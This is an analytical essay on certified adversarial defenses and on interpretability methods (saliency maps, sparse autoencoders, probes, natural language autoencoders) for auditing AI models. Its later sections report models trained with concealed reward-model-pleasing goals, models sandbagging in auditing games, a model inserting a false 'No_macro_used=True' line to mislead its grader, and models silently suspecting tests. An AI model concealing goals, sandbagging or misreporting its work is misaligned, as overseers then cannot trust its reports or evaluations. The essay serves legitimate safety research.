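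The skeptics are probably right about the defenses, which use neither the norm bound nor the formula that Mądry and colleagues proposed. They are less convincing about the testing. Companies would surely have learned to test against determined attackers eventually, because users began to jailbreak chatbots in public, but they might have trusted more weak defenses before then. Better testing is a real benefit, but it is a by-product of the research. The early papers promised networks that small image changes could not fool, and thirteen years later no such network exists even for sorting tiny photographs into ten categories.

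## Did certified defenses guarantee anything users needed?

Certified defenses were meant to end the cycle of some researchers proposing defenses and others breaking them. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) pointed out that no defense guaranteed anything about future attacks, and argued that only a security proof could break the cycle. Privacy researchers already had such proofs for differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from published statistics. A year later, Raghunathan and colleagues opened their paper on certified defenses by asking whether they could "somehow end this arms race."

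Proofs were worth seeking because even a thorough attack can miss a network's errors. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a network still read correctly after a 200-step attack with ten random restarts. An exhaustive search found a change, no larger than the attack was allowed, that made the network read it as a two.

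### Following a range of values through the network

Gowal and colleagues used interval bound propagation, one of the simplest proof methods, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

1. Replace each pixel value with the range that the attacker can reach. If the value is 0.5 and the attacker may change it by 0.1, the range is 0.4 to 0.6.
2. For each weighted sum in the next layer, work out the smallest and largest possible totals. If the incoming ranges have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the new midpoints are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r. Here W stands for the weights, b for constants that the layer adds, and |W| for the weights without their minus signs.
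3. Pass both ends of each range through the layer's simple function, such as the one that turns negative sums into zero.
4. Continue to the last layer. If the lowest possible score for the right category is above the highest possible score for every other category, no allowed change can alter the answer.

All this takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The ranges always contain every value that can occur, so a successful proof is valid, but they may be much too wide. Suppose one unit carries x, another carries a copy of x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the two units as if they could vary separately. When x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, it therefore computes a minimum of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and a maximum of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Later layers can magnify the error. In an ordinary network the final ranges usually overlap,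 and the proof fails even for pictures whose classification no attack can change.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If we treat x between 0.4 and 0.5 and x between 0.5 and 0.6 as separate cases, the bounds shrink to −0.1 and 0.1. Exact verification programs keep splitting until they find a proof or a counterexample. They can also split by whether a unit's sum is negative or positive, but 30 undecided units already give more than a billion combinations.

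Gowal and colleagues instead changed the network to suit the proof. They trained it on its worst possible scores, using the bottom of the range for the right category and the top for the others, and gradually raised the attacker's limit from zero. The network learned weights that kept the simple ranges fairly tight.

Another family of methods limits how much a network can amplify any change to its input. This limit is the network's Lipschitz constant, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on it. If the constant is 1 and the top score leads the runner-up by 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, can alter the answer. The size of a change here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each color value. The proof needs only one run of the network, but the designer has to build every layer to respect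 the limit.

### Proof by majority vote

The methods above had trouble with large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got around this by treating the classifier as a black box. They built a new classifier from it, whose answer is whichever category the old one chooses most often when someone adds random noise to the picture. To certify an answer, their algorithm does the following:

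1. Make 100 noisy copies of the picture, run the classifier on each, and note the most common category.
2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often the classifier chooses that category.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of that category, with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the category and a radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise decline to answer.

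Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. Unless the sample was misleading, which has a 0.1 percent chance, no change smaller than 1.16 in Euclidean size can alter the majority vote on the picture.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the picture. We know that 99 percent of the cloud falls in the top category, but not where the boundary with the other categories lies. The worst case is a flat boundary directly across the path of the attacker's change. That boundary must be 2.33σ from the center to leave 99 percent of the cloud on one side. If the attacker moves the picture by less than this, more than half of the cloud stays on the top category's side and the vote comes out the same.

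The method worked at a larger scale than earlier proofs had. On ImageNet, the classifier labeled 49 percent of Cohen and colleagues' test photographs correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, a share called the certified accuracy. But certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting from 100 copies without certifying took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier then declined to answer 12 percent of the time. An attacker can also make it decline more often with changes smaller than the certified radius, because the proof rules out only a different answer, not a failure to answer.

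### How much a radius covers

A radius of 0.5 allows only a small change to each pixel value when the attacker spreads the change over the whole picture. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If values run from 0 to 1 and all change by the same amount, each can change by at most 0.5/388, which is about a third of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

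Ordinary image files can't store a third of a level, so the smallest real change to a value is one level. The guarantee covers a change of that size in at most 16,256 of the values, or 11 percent of them. Covering the usual benchmark limit of 8 levels everywhere would require a radius of about 12, but Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy had already fallen to 12 percent at a radius of 3. The certificate does cover some quite visible changes, such as altering a single value by almost half its range. But for changes spread over the picture, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) seems right to say that the radii from smoothing are typically smaller than changes nobody can see.

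Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest that any proof can certify from the category probabilities alone. For any larger change to the input, some classifier with the same probabilities would flip its vote. To certify a larger radius, researchers have to use stronger noise or know more about the classifier.

Cohen and colleagues anticipated the objection that guarantees must shrink as pictures grow. They replied that high-resolution pictures tolerate more noise, because a viewer can average neighboring pixels. Going from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 turns each pixel into a block of 16, and averaging 16 values cuts random noise by a factor of four. One can therefore use four times the noise and get four times the radius. This is a fair answer, but it only keeps the guarantee per pixel about the same. In their tests, raising the noise from 0.25 to 1.0 also cut ordinary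 accuracy on ImageNet from 67 to 44 percent.

### The price in accuracy

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, meaning they proved that their network would classify those photographs correctly even if every pixel value changed by up to 8/255. A network from a 2020 conference paper, listed on RobustBench, classified 44.73 percent of unaltered photographs correctly and was certified on 32.24 percent. It classified 32.64 percent correctly under RobustBench's attack, so a perfect proof could have added at most 0.4 points, and loose bounds were no longer the problem. Making the network easy to prove things about had made it poor at recognizing pictures. The best networks without proofs classify about 74 percent correctly under attack.

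Progress since then has been slow. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports current results for networks trained with methods derived from interval bounds. *LipNeXt* by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reports the best results for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. The table's last column converts each limit into the change it covers when every color value moves by the same amount, assuming pictures of 224 by 224 pixels for ImageNet.

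| Photographs and limit | Correct on ordinary photographs | Provably correct | Covered change to every value, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.09 |
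| ImageNet, Euclidean 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.66 |

At the 8/255 limit, certified accuracy has risen by about three and a half points in eight years. Ordinary accuracy has improved more, from 44.73 percent in the 2020 network to 57.19 percent. Faster computers alone would not raise certified accuracy much. The verification program ran out of time on only 1.34 percent of the photographs at this limit, so certified accuracy would stay below 37 percent even if every unfinished proof succeeded.

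The Euclidean results look far better mostly because their limits are smaller. The 81.7 percent figure is for a limit that covers a change of less than one brightness level across the picture. At a limit that covers about two levels, the Euclidean method certifies 55.8 percent and the per-value method 66.04 percent. Neither guarantee includes the other, since the Euclidean one also covers a large change to a few values.

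Hu and colleagues showed that these networks keep improving as they grow, which earlier ones hardly did, but the gains are small. Doubling their ImageNet network from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 21.1 to 22.4 percent. Cohen and colleagues had reached 37 percent at that radius in 2019, though their guarantee was only 99.9 percent certain and required thousands of times more runs of the network.

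### Did the proofs hold?

Mathematically, they did. The 2017 argument was right on the narrow point that a correctly certified defense, unlike the defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke, needs no adaptive evaluation, because its proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The programs that issue the certificates have a worse record. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in a well-known certifier for Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Some certifiers also estimate the Lipschitz constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large. With a true constant of 2 and an estimate of 1.6, for example, the program would overstate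 every radius by a quarter.

Rounding also causes trouble, because the theorems are about exact numbers and computers use approximate ones. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for checking counterexamples for the 2026 competition because, under the old rules, one program could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers could count as correct.

The competition shows how much exact verification has improved. It set 3,618 problems on 553 networks, the largest with 138 million weights. The winning program solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track and got one wrong. The fourth-placed program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so users can't yet trust every verifier. Two researchers built the second-placed program with Anthropic's Claude in two months, and it gave no wrong answers. If AI can write good verifiers this quickly, a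 shortage of tools may soon no longer be a reason to forgo verification.

The high success rate doesn't mean verification is easy for networks in general. The organizers allowed at most six hours per set of problems, and the people proposing them had to choose problems that fit within that limit. A deliberately simple program solved 1,551 of them. The 138-million-weight network is an old image classifier, and the largest language models have thousands of times as many weights.

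### Was the proven property the one people needed?

A certificate guarantees that all pictures close to a given one get the same label, but that label may be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong about a picture stays confidently wrong about the pictures near it. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer, which would get a certificate for every picture.

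The limits of a certificate matter more in use than in the laboratory, where researchers know the right labels and start from unaltered pictures. Suppose a website's filter labels an uploaded picture harmless, with a certified radius of 0.5, but the uploader may have altered the picture first. If the alteration was smaller than 0.5, the original would have got the same label. If it was larger, the certificate doesn't cover the original. The operator sees only the uploaded picture, so can't tell whether or how much it was altered.

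The certificate is therefore useful only if something keeps the attacker within the limit, and, as Gilmer and his co-authors argued, few real attackers face such a limit. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) listed ways to get around certified defenses without contradicting the theorem, such as making larger changes to a picture or creating one from scratch with a generative model.

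Cullen and colleagues went further and warned that certificates could make systems less secure. An attacker who can see the radius learns where not to search. This danger is real, but the operator can avoid it by keeping the radius private. A company that believes it has a guarantee may also neglect other precautions, which they call "security theater". They argued that this was likely but did not measure it. By their own account, certification research had stayed at a low level of technical readiness, so there may not have been many users to mislead.

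The problem is worse for language models. Rando and colleagues saw "little hope" of defenses with principled foundations for these models, because a proof needs a precise definition of failure and a limit on what the attacker can do, and research on language models usually has neither. Researchers have certified some text classifiers against a limited number of edits to the input, but a person who wants a forbidden answer can rewrite the whole request. Another obstacle is that the attention layers in today's language models have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer, the type of network that uses these layers, with certificates comparable to those of older image networks.

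### Where proofs fit the task

Verification looks much more useful for small networks that control machines. The competition has long included ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. A safety property might be that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this would cover every such situation, including ones nobody has recorded, and pilots and regulators would want to know that it holds. When researchers first checked the ten standard properties, some proofs took days and some never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

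Another set of problems, called cersyve, combines a controller with equations for how the machine moves. The verifier has to show that the machine can't leave its safe region from any state within given bounds. This guarantee covers the whole system, though it depends on the equations being accurate. Proving it is feasible mainly because the problems are small, with two to six numbers describing the state and a few thousand weights in the network.

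Guarantees are weak again when a system uses a camera. One set of problems in the competition is about whether a robot's classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves. That is a sensible question, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimeter, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree.

Regulators have shown some interest. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint technical report in 2023 on using formal methods, the mathematical checking of software and hardware, to gain confidence in learned systems. The competition also includes a Collins network for deciding when equipment needs maintenance. None of this shows that an aircraft flies with a certified network or that a regulator requires one.

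Researchers have tried to extend the approach to chatbots. They wanted to guarantee that a filter recognizes when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, however the user words the question. They generated many rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. A verifier then proves that a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. Still, robustness to rewording is more relevant than robustness to a few changed letters.

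### Replies from defenders

Defenders of certification can argue that partial protection is better than none, and Cullen and colleagues accept this. A certificate permanently rules out one kind of attack, and the operator can add other defenses against the rest. The argument is strongest where certification barely reduces ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, it reduces ordinary accuracy by more than a third, and the extra mistakes would greatly help an attacker who can choose any picture.

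Defenders of this research can also point to benefits that have little to do with attackers. Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant are useful for simulating audio circuits, where the limit guarantees that a repeated calculation settles on an answer. A similar limit helps privacy researchers decide how much noise to add to hide one person's data.

The most ambitious reply is to prove different things. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof doesn't have to cover a huge network's internal workings, because a large AI system could design a small controller and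 the verifier could check only the controller. This avoids the two worst problems of certified image classifiers, since it can prove properties that people care about, and the system being verified can be small.

The hard part is then writing the model and the specification, and critics doubt that anyone can do this for the most dangerous uses of AI. A few equations can describe the relevant world for a collision-avoidance system. A laboratory robot is harder, because although it may be possible to prove that the robot never mixes two chemicals on a list, proving that nothing it makes could be used to hurt someone would require an accurate model of chemistry, the human body and the people who handle the product.

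## Did interpretability reveal what simpler methods could not?

A proof can guarantee that a classifier's answer will survive small changes, but it doesn't explain why the classifier gave that answer. Interpretability researchers wanted explanations, which they expected would help people know when to trust a model and help engineers debug it, for instance by discovering that it relied on a biased clue. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mentioned that explanations might also satisfy regulators, and in a 2025 essay Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still cited decisions that the law requires someone to explain. The most ambitious hope was that auditors could catch a model that was deceiving them. By 2023 this was the main motivation for the research, according to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's critique *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

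Someone worried about a model can question it, read its written reasoning, search its training data, or have a second model check its answers, all without access to the model's internal activity. An interpretability method is worth using if it finds something these methods miss, or finds the same thing with less effort.

### Maps of the pixels that mattered

The simplest saliency map uses the same kind of slopes as an attack on a classifier:

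1. Run a photograph of a bird through the classifier and note the score for "bird".
2. Compute the slope of that score for each pixel.
3. Draw a new picture in which the pixels with the steepest slopes are the brightest.

If S(x) is the score for picture x, the map is ∂S/∂x. For a two-pixel picture with the score 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the map is (3, −0.5), so changing x₁ changes the score six times as much as changing x₂ by the same amount.

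These maps tend to be noisy, and the slope can be close to zero for a pixel that mattered a lot, because the score has leveled off. Researchers therefore invented many variants. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes as the calculation moves back through the network. GradCAM computes slopes for a late layer of the network instead of for the pixels. The inventors were often guided by how good the maps looked.

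Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map of what the network learned should change completely. The plain slope maps and GradCAM did change. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM produced nearly the same maps however many layers the researchers randomized.

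In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. Its answers on new pictures were no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant to this network's answer. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. People may have found the maps convincing because they outlined the bird.

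After the researchers randomized the weights, the integrated gradients map still showed the bird's outline, but it no longer matched the original map on which pixels raised the score and which lowered it. Someone looking at the two maps could easily miss that difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the original test of guided backpropagation had confounding factors, and designed tasks to remove them. On those tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. The method may therefore be more informative than it looked in 2018, but this result does not justify judging saliency maps by eye.

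Critics have also overstated the 2018 result. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took this kind of test as evidence against saliency maps in general, although two of the best-known methods passed. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it helps anyone find a fault or predict a mistake.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

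Saliency maps explain one decision at a time, while feature visualization is supposed to show what a part of the network responds to in general. The researcher starts with a random picture, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect one unit's activity, adjusts the pixels to increase that activity, and repeats this many times. The result is an exaggerated picture of whatever activates the unit, such as whiskers.

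A simpler approach is to pick out the real photographs that excite the unit most. AI Frontiers takes an illustration from a study that found this works better, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. (CNNs are a common type of image network.) This approach still requires access to the unit's activity, but no invented pictures.

Real examples can mislead too. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single unit and saw a clear pattern. When they searched a different collection of text, the pattern disappeared and other kinds of sentences activated the unit most. Many units in image networks also respond to several unrelated things, and visualizations not selected for clarity are often strange and abstract. Several groups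 wrote programs to label every unit in a vision network automatically, but Segerie objected that this had not changed how anyone makes vision systems safer.

### Breaking activity into features

Single units may be hard to interpret partly because a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept would then be spread over many units, and each unit would help represent many concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these concepts without researchers having to specify them beforehand.

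At a given layer, a language model's activity for one word is a long list of numbers, h. The autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, chosen from a very large collection:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant and each f is the strength of one feature. The strengths are never negative, and most of them are zero. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes the strengths, to make

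‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

as small as possible on average. The squared distance penalizes an inaccurate copy, the sum of strengths penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and try to name it. It might respond to question marks, for example, or to chocolate in recipes.

The penalty on strength has side effects, one of which is that the autoencoder systematically understates how active its features are. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tried to reduce these side effects with a new design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose a single feature, with a direction of length 1, could reproduce h perfectly at strength a. Training minimizes (a − f)² + λf, and the best value is f = a − λ/2. If a is 1 and λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives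 a strength of 0.9 instead of 1.

It is also hard to know whether the features are the model's own concepts, because nobody has a list of those to compare them with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. Real networks may differ from the artificial data, but such a low figure is a bad sign when the answer is known. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent the first half of 2024 mainly on getting autoencoders to reproduce a network's activations more accurately. He later said he had not learned much from that period.

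### A contest with linear probes

The team then tested whether the autoencoders were useful. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well the autoencoders detected harmful intent in messages to a chatbot. The task is realistic because users disguise harmful requests with jailbreaks, and a detector has to recognize disguises it has never seen.

The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well on new disguises because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They compared this classifier with a linear probe, which can use all the model's activity at once. Both methods were applied to the same layer of Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion weights.

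The researchers trained on 4,046 messages and checked the results on 1,014 more of the same kind. Another 3,850 messages came from different collections and included jailbreaks absent from training. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a harmful request that the model only had to repeat in capital letters.

The score was the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training messages and the similar ones, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

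The best single autoencoder feature couldn't separate even the training messages. A classifier using about 20 features could, and it also did well on similar messages. On unfamiliar messages it did distinctly worse than the probe, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy ĥ instead of the original activity h. The probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar messages but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, from 0.999 to about 0.95. On the unfamiliar messages, it therefore ranked roughly one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that the probe needed.

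One objection is that this tests only one use. Smith and colleagues made a similar point, and were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won. "Harmful intent" might depend on many of the model's concepts, or on the judgment of whoever labeled the messages. A classifier limited to a few features would then do badly no matter how accurate those features were.

Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have made them change course. But other groups had found similar problems when they used sparse autoencoders for other kinds of detection, for removing knowledge and for steering, though a team at Anthropic found them slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar comparison on a wide variety of datasets, in which autoencoders rarely won. Smith and colleagues argued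 that if the technique were a large advance, good uses should not be so hard to find.

The better-performing method, a linear probe, doesn't explain much either. It can flag a message as probably harmful, but it can't show why. Its success shows the value of access to a model's internal activity more than the value of understanding that activity. And because both methods use internal activity, the experiment doesn't show that either one outperforms a classifier that uses only the text.

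### When nobody knows what to look for

Nanda later gave a more favorable summary of his team's experience with sparse autoencoders. He said they do well when researchers have no idea what is happening in a system and want hypotheses, but do worse than linear probes and simple steering when researchers already know the concept they want to detect or change.

In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, for example, one of the features that best distinguished harmful from harmless messages seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that the harmless set contained questions while the harmful set contained only instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. The method that identified these features may therefore have contributed to the linear probe's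 near-perfect score on unfamiliar messages, even though the probe outperformed it.

Simpler methods can often find such flaws too. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by running a linear probe over a large amount of ordinary text and reading the passages that scored highest. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which sparse autoencoders looked promising, but their advantage disappeared once the team worked hard on a rival method. This discouraged the team, who wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Autoencoders may still save time, since the question-mark feature turned up without anyone designing a test for it.

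### Searching for a planted motive

The claim that interpretability can detect deception is hard to test because nobody knows which real models have hidden aims. Researchers have therefore planted such aims in models, as in the hidden-goal experiment mentioned earlier, and they call the search for them an auditing game.

In that game, run in 2025, three of the four teams of human auditors found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026). The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and used in RLHF. The model's training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 mistaken preferences shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

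Some auditors used interpretability tools, but the game is weak evidence that they needed them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that earlier success at this task "crucially relied on training data access". They also cited an experiment in which sparse autoencoders helped AI auditors only when researchers had trained the autoencoders on data that included the invented documents. This fits Google DeepMind's concession that some solutions were really a search through the documents.

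*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another game, which was harder for the auditors. It used ten models, some of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. Auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify the sandbagging models. The team tried sparse autoencoders and probes for sandbagging only after it had learned the answers, and methods chosen that way often look better than they would in a blind test, so the game doesn't prove that auditors need access to internal activity. It also had only one auditing team and ten models, too few to measure how often any method succeeds.

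### Translating activity into sentences

The most promising recent method is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026. It translates a model's activity into ordinary sentences, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that people must then interpret. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the unfavorable study of sparse autoencoders, was one of the new method's main developers.

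1. Record the activity h of the model under study at one point in a text.
2. Give h to a modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, which writes a short description.
3. Give only the description to another copy, the reconstructor, which tries to recover h from it.
4. Train both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and the reconstruction.

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, because otherwise the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The reconstructions captured 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the model's activity after this first stage, and 60 to 80 percent after full training. The training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true, so the two models could in principle invent a private code. To check for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly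 worse, so the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic used the method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model fixating on the idea that the user's native language was Russian, often well before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. The team guessed that some training questions had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and then found such examples. A search of the data for mismatched languages would also have found them, but the team got the idea to look from the descriptions.

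Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, a kind of small program, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Descriptions of its internal activity presented the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, although its written output never mentioned this. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false statement, but the internal activity gave evidence of the motive, which the script alone could not show.

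The descriptions also suggested that models often suspect they are being tested without saying so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of this on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure was 16 percent in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while writing code, although it never voiced the suspicion there. The figure was below 1 percent in ordinary use by people who had agreed to share their data.

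These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. The researchers sampled 50 points in each of the model's responses and counted the response if the description of even one point mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 did so by mistake, about 5 percent of responses would be counted wrongly, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The low figure for ordinary use suggests that such mistakes are rare there, but they could be more common in texts that look like exam questions. Better evidence is that the figures moved as expected, rising when the researchers steered the model toward thinking it was in a test and falling or staying the same when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

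A simpler method would be to show the model the conversation and ask whether it was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accepted that this might work as well. They preferred to use internal activity because a model might answer dishonestly, and because the question might prompt it to notice clues it had missed the first time. These are good reasons in principle, but they aren't evidence of which method is more accurate.

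### Was there a gain over searching the data?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did compare methods on the model with the planted goal of scoring highly with reward models, this time with AI agents as the auditors. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

Without training data, agents won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new method and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read in descriptions of the model's activity that this was a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, whether or not agents had the training data. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits.

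Searching the training data worked well when agents could search only the early part, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the new method added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there, and the new method helped them.

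So a method without access to internal activity did as well when the auditor had the right documents and looked in the right place. Anthropic argues that this won't always be possible, since the data responsible for a fault may be extremely rare, or no particular data may be responsible. That seems right, but the fault in this experiment was planted and could be clearly traced through documents. During the work, the team also added a grading rule that gave credit for evidence from a model's internals, because it thought the earlier rules undervalued such evidence. The change is reasonable, but it favors the new method.

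The method's worst flaw is that its descriptions can contain fabricated claims. One description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. People can check such claims against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Broad themes were more often accurate than details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several points in a text were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test by other means. The method also takes too much computation for routine monitoring, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each point it examines.

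Linear probes, by contrast, don't explain a model's behavior, but they are cheap enough to run on every conversation. Anthropic's latest defense against jailbreaks uses one this way. The earlier version did the same job by reading only text but cost much more, so the main benefit of using the model's internal activity in this case is saving money.

### Two critiques and some replies

Segerie argued in a 2023 critique that whenever someone wants to do something with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He called detecting deception out of reach, citing a scale by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on which only the top two of eight levels of interpretability would help against deception. Segerie thought the field had reached level two. He added that if Google DeepMind ever announced finding deception in a language model, it would probably have used ordinary prompting.

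He also objected to listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would use them or to one that recognizes them in photographs. A model could also be dangerous without any feature for deception, because it might behave well, with no plan to do otherwise, until an opportunity to cause harm arose.

Segerie has since reviewed the critique claim by claim and accepted that some of it was wrong. He decided that "out of reach" was too strong, though he still thought auditing a model for deception was much simpler without interpretability. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he no longer thought interpretability was likely to do harm by speeding up AI progress. But he still couldn't name a technique for reverse-engineering networks that beat older methods on a realistic task.

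That last claim is now harder to defend. The planted-motive experiment isn't fully realistic, but the other tools available there did clearly worse than interpretability when the auditor had no training data. His prediction about prompting has been fairly accurate. People first found many of the problems described here, including the answers in Russian, by noticing odd behavior, and interpretability then helped find the cause.

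Hendrycks and Hiscott gave a more general reason for pessimism. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, or a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to compress the model about a billion times. If this were possible, they argued, nobody would have needed such a large model. Compression also tends to drop rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They judged the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent".

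Potts, responding to similar arguments a few months later, pointed out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. This is a fair answer to the claim that the task is hopeless, but it doesn't address the size of the explanation. A better answer is that a useful explanation need not cover the whole model. For example, the reason Claude answered in Russian fits in one sentence. The argument about compression mainly undermines the hope of certifying that a model contains nothing dangerous, because certification can't leave out the rare cases.

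Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns in a model's internal activity across many units and uses them to detect or change its behavior. Linear probes and steering both work on patterns of this kind, so results since 2025 support this recommendation better than they support the pair's judgment of how much interpretability research has produced.

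### Which promises were met

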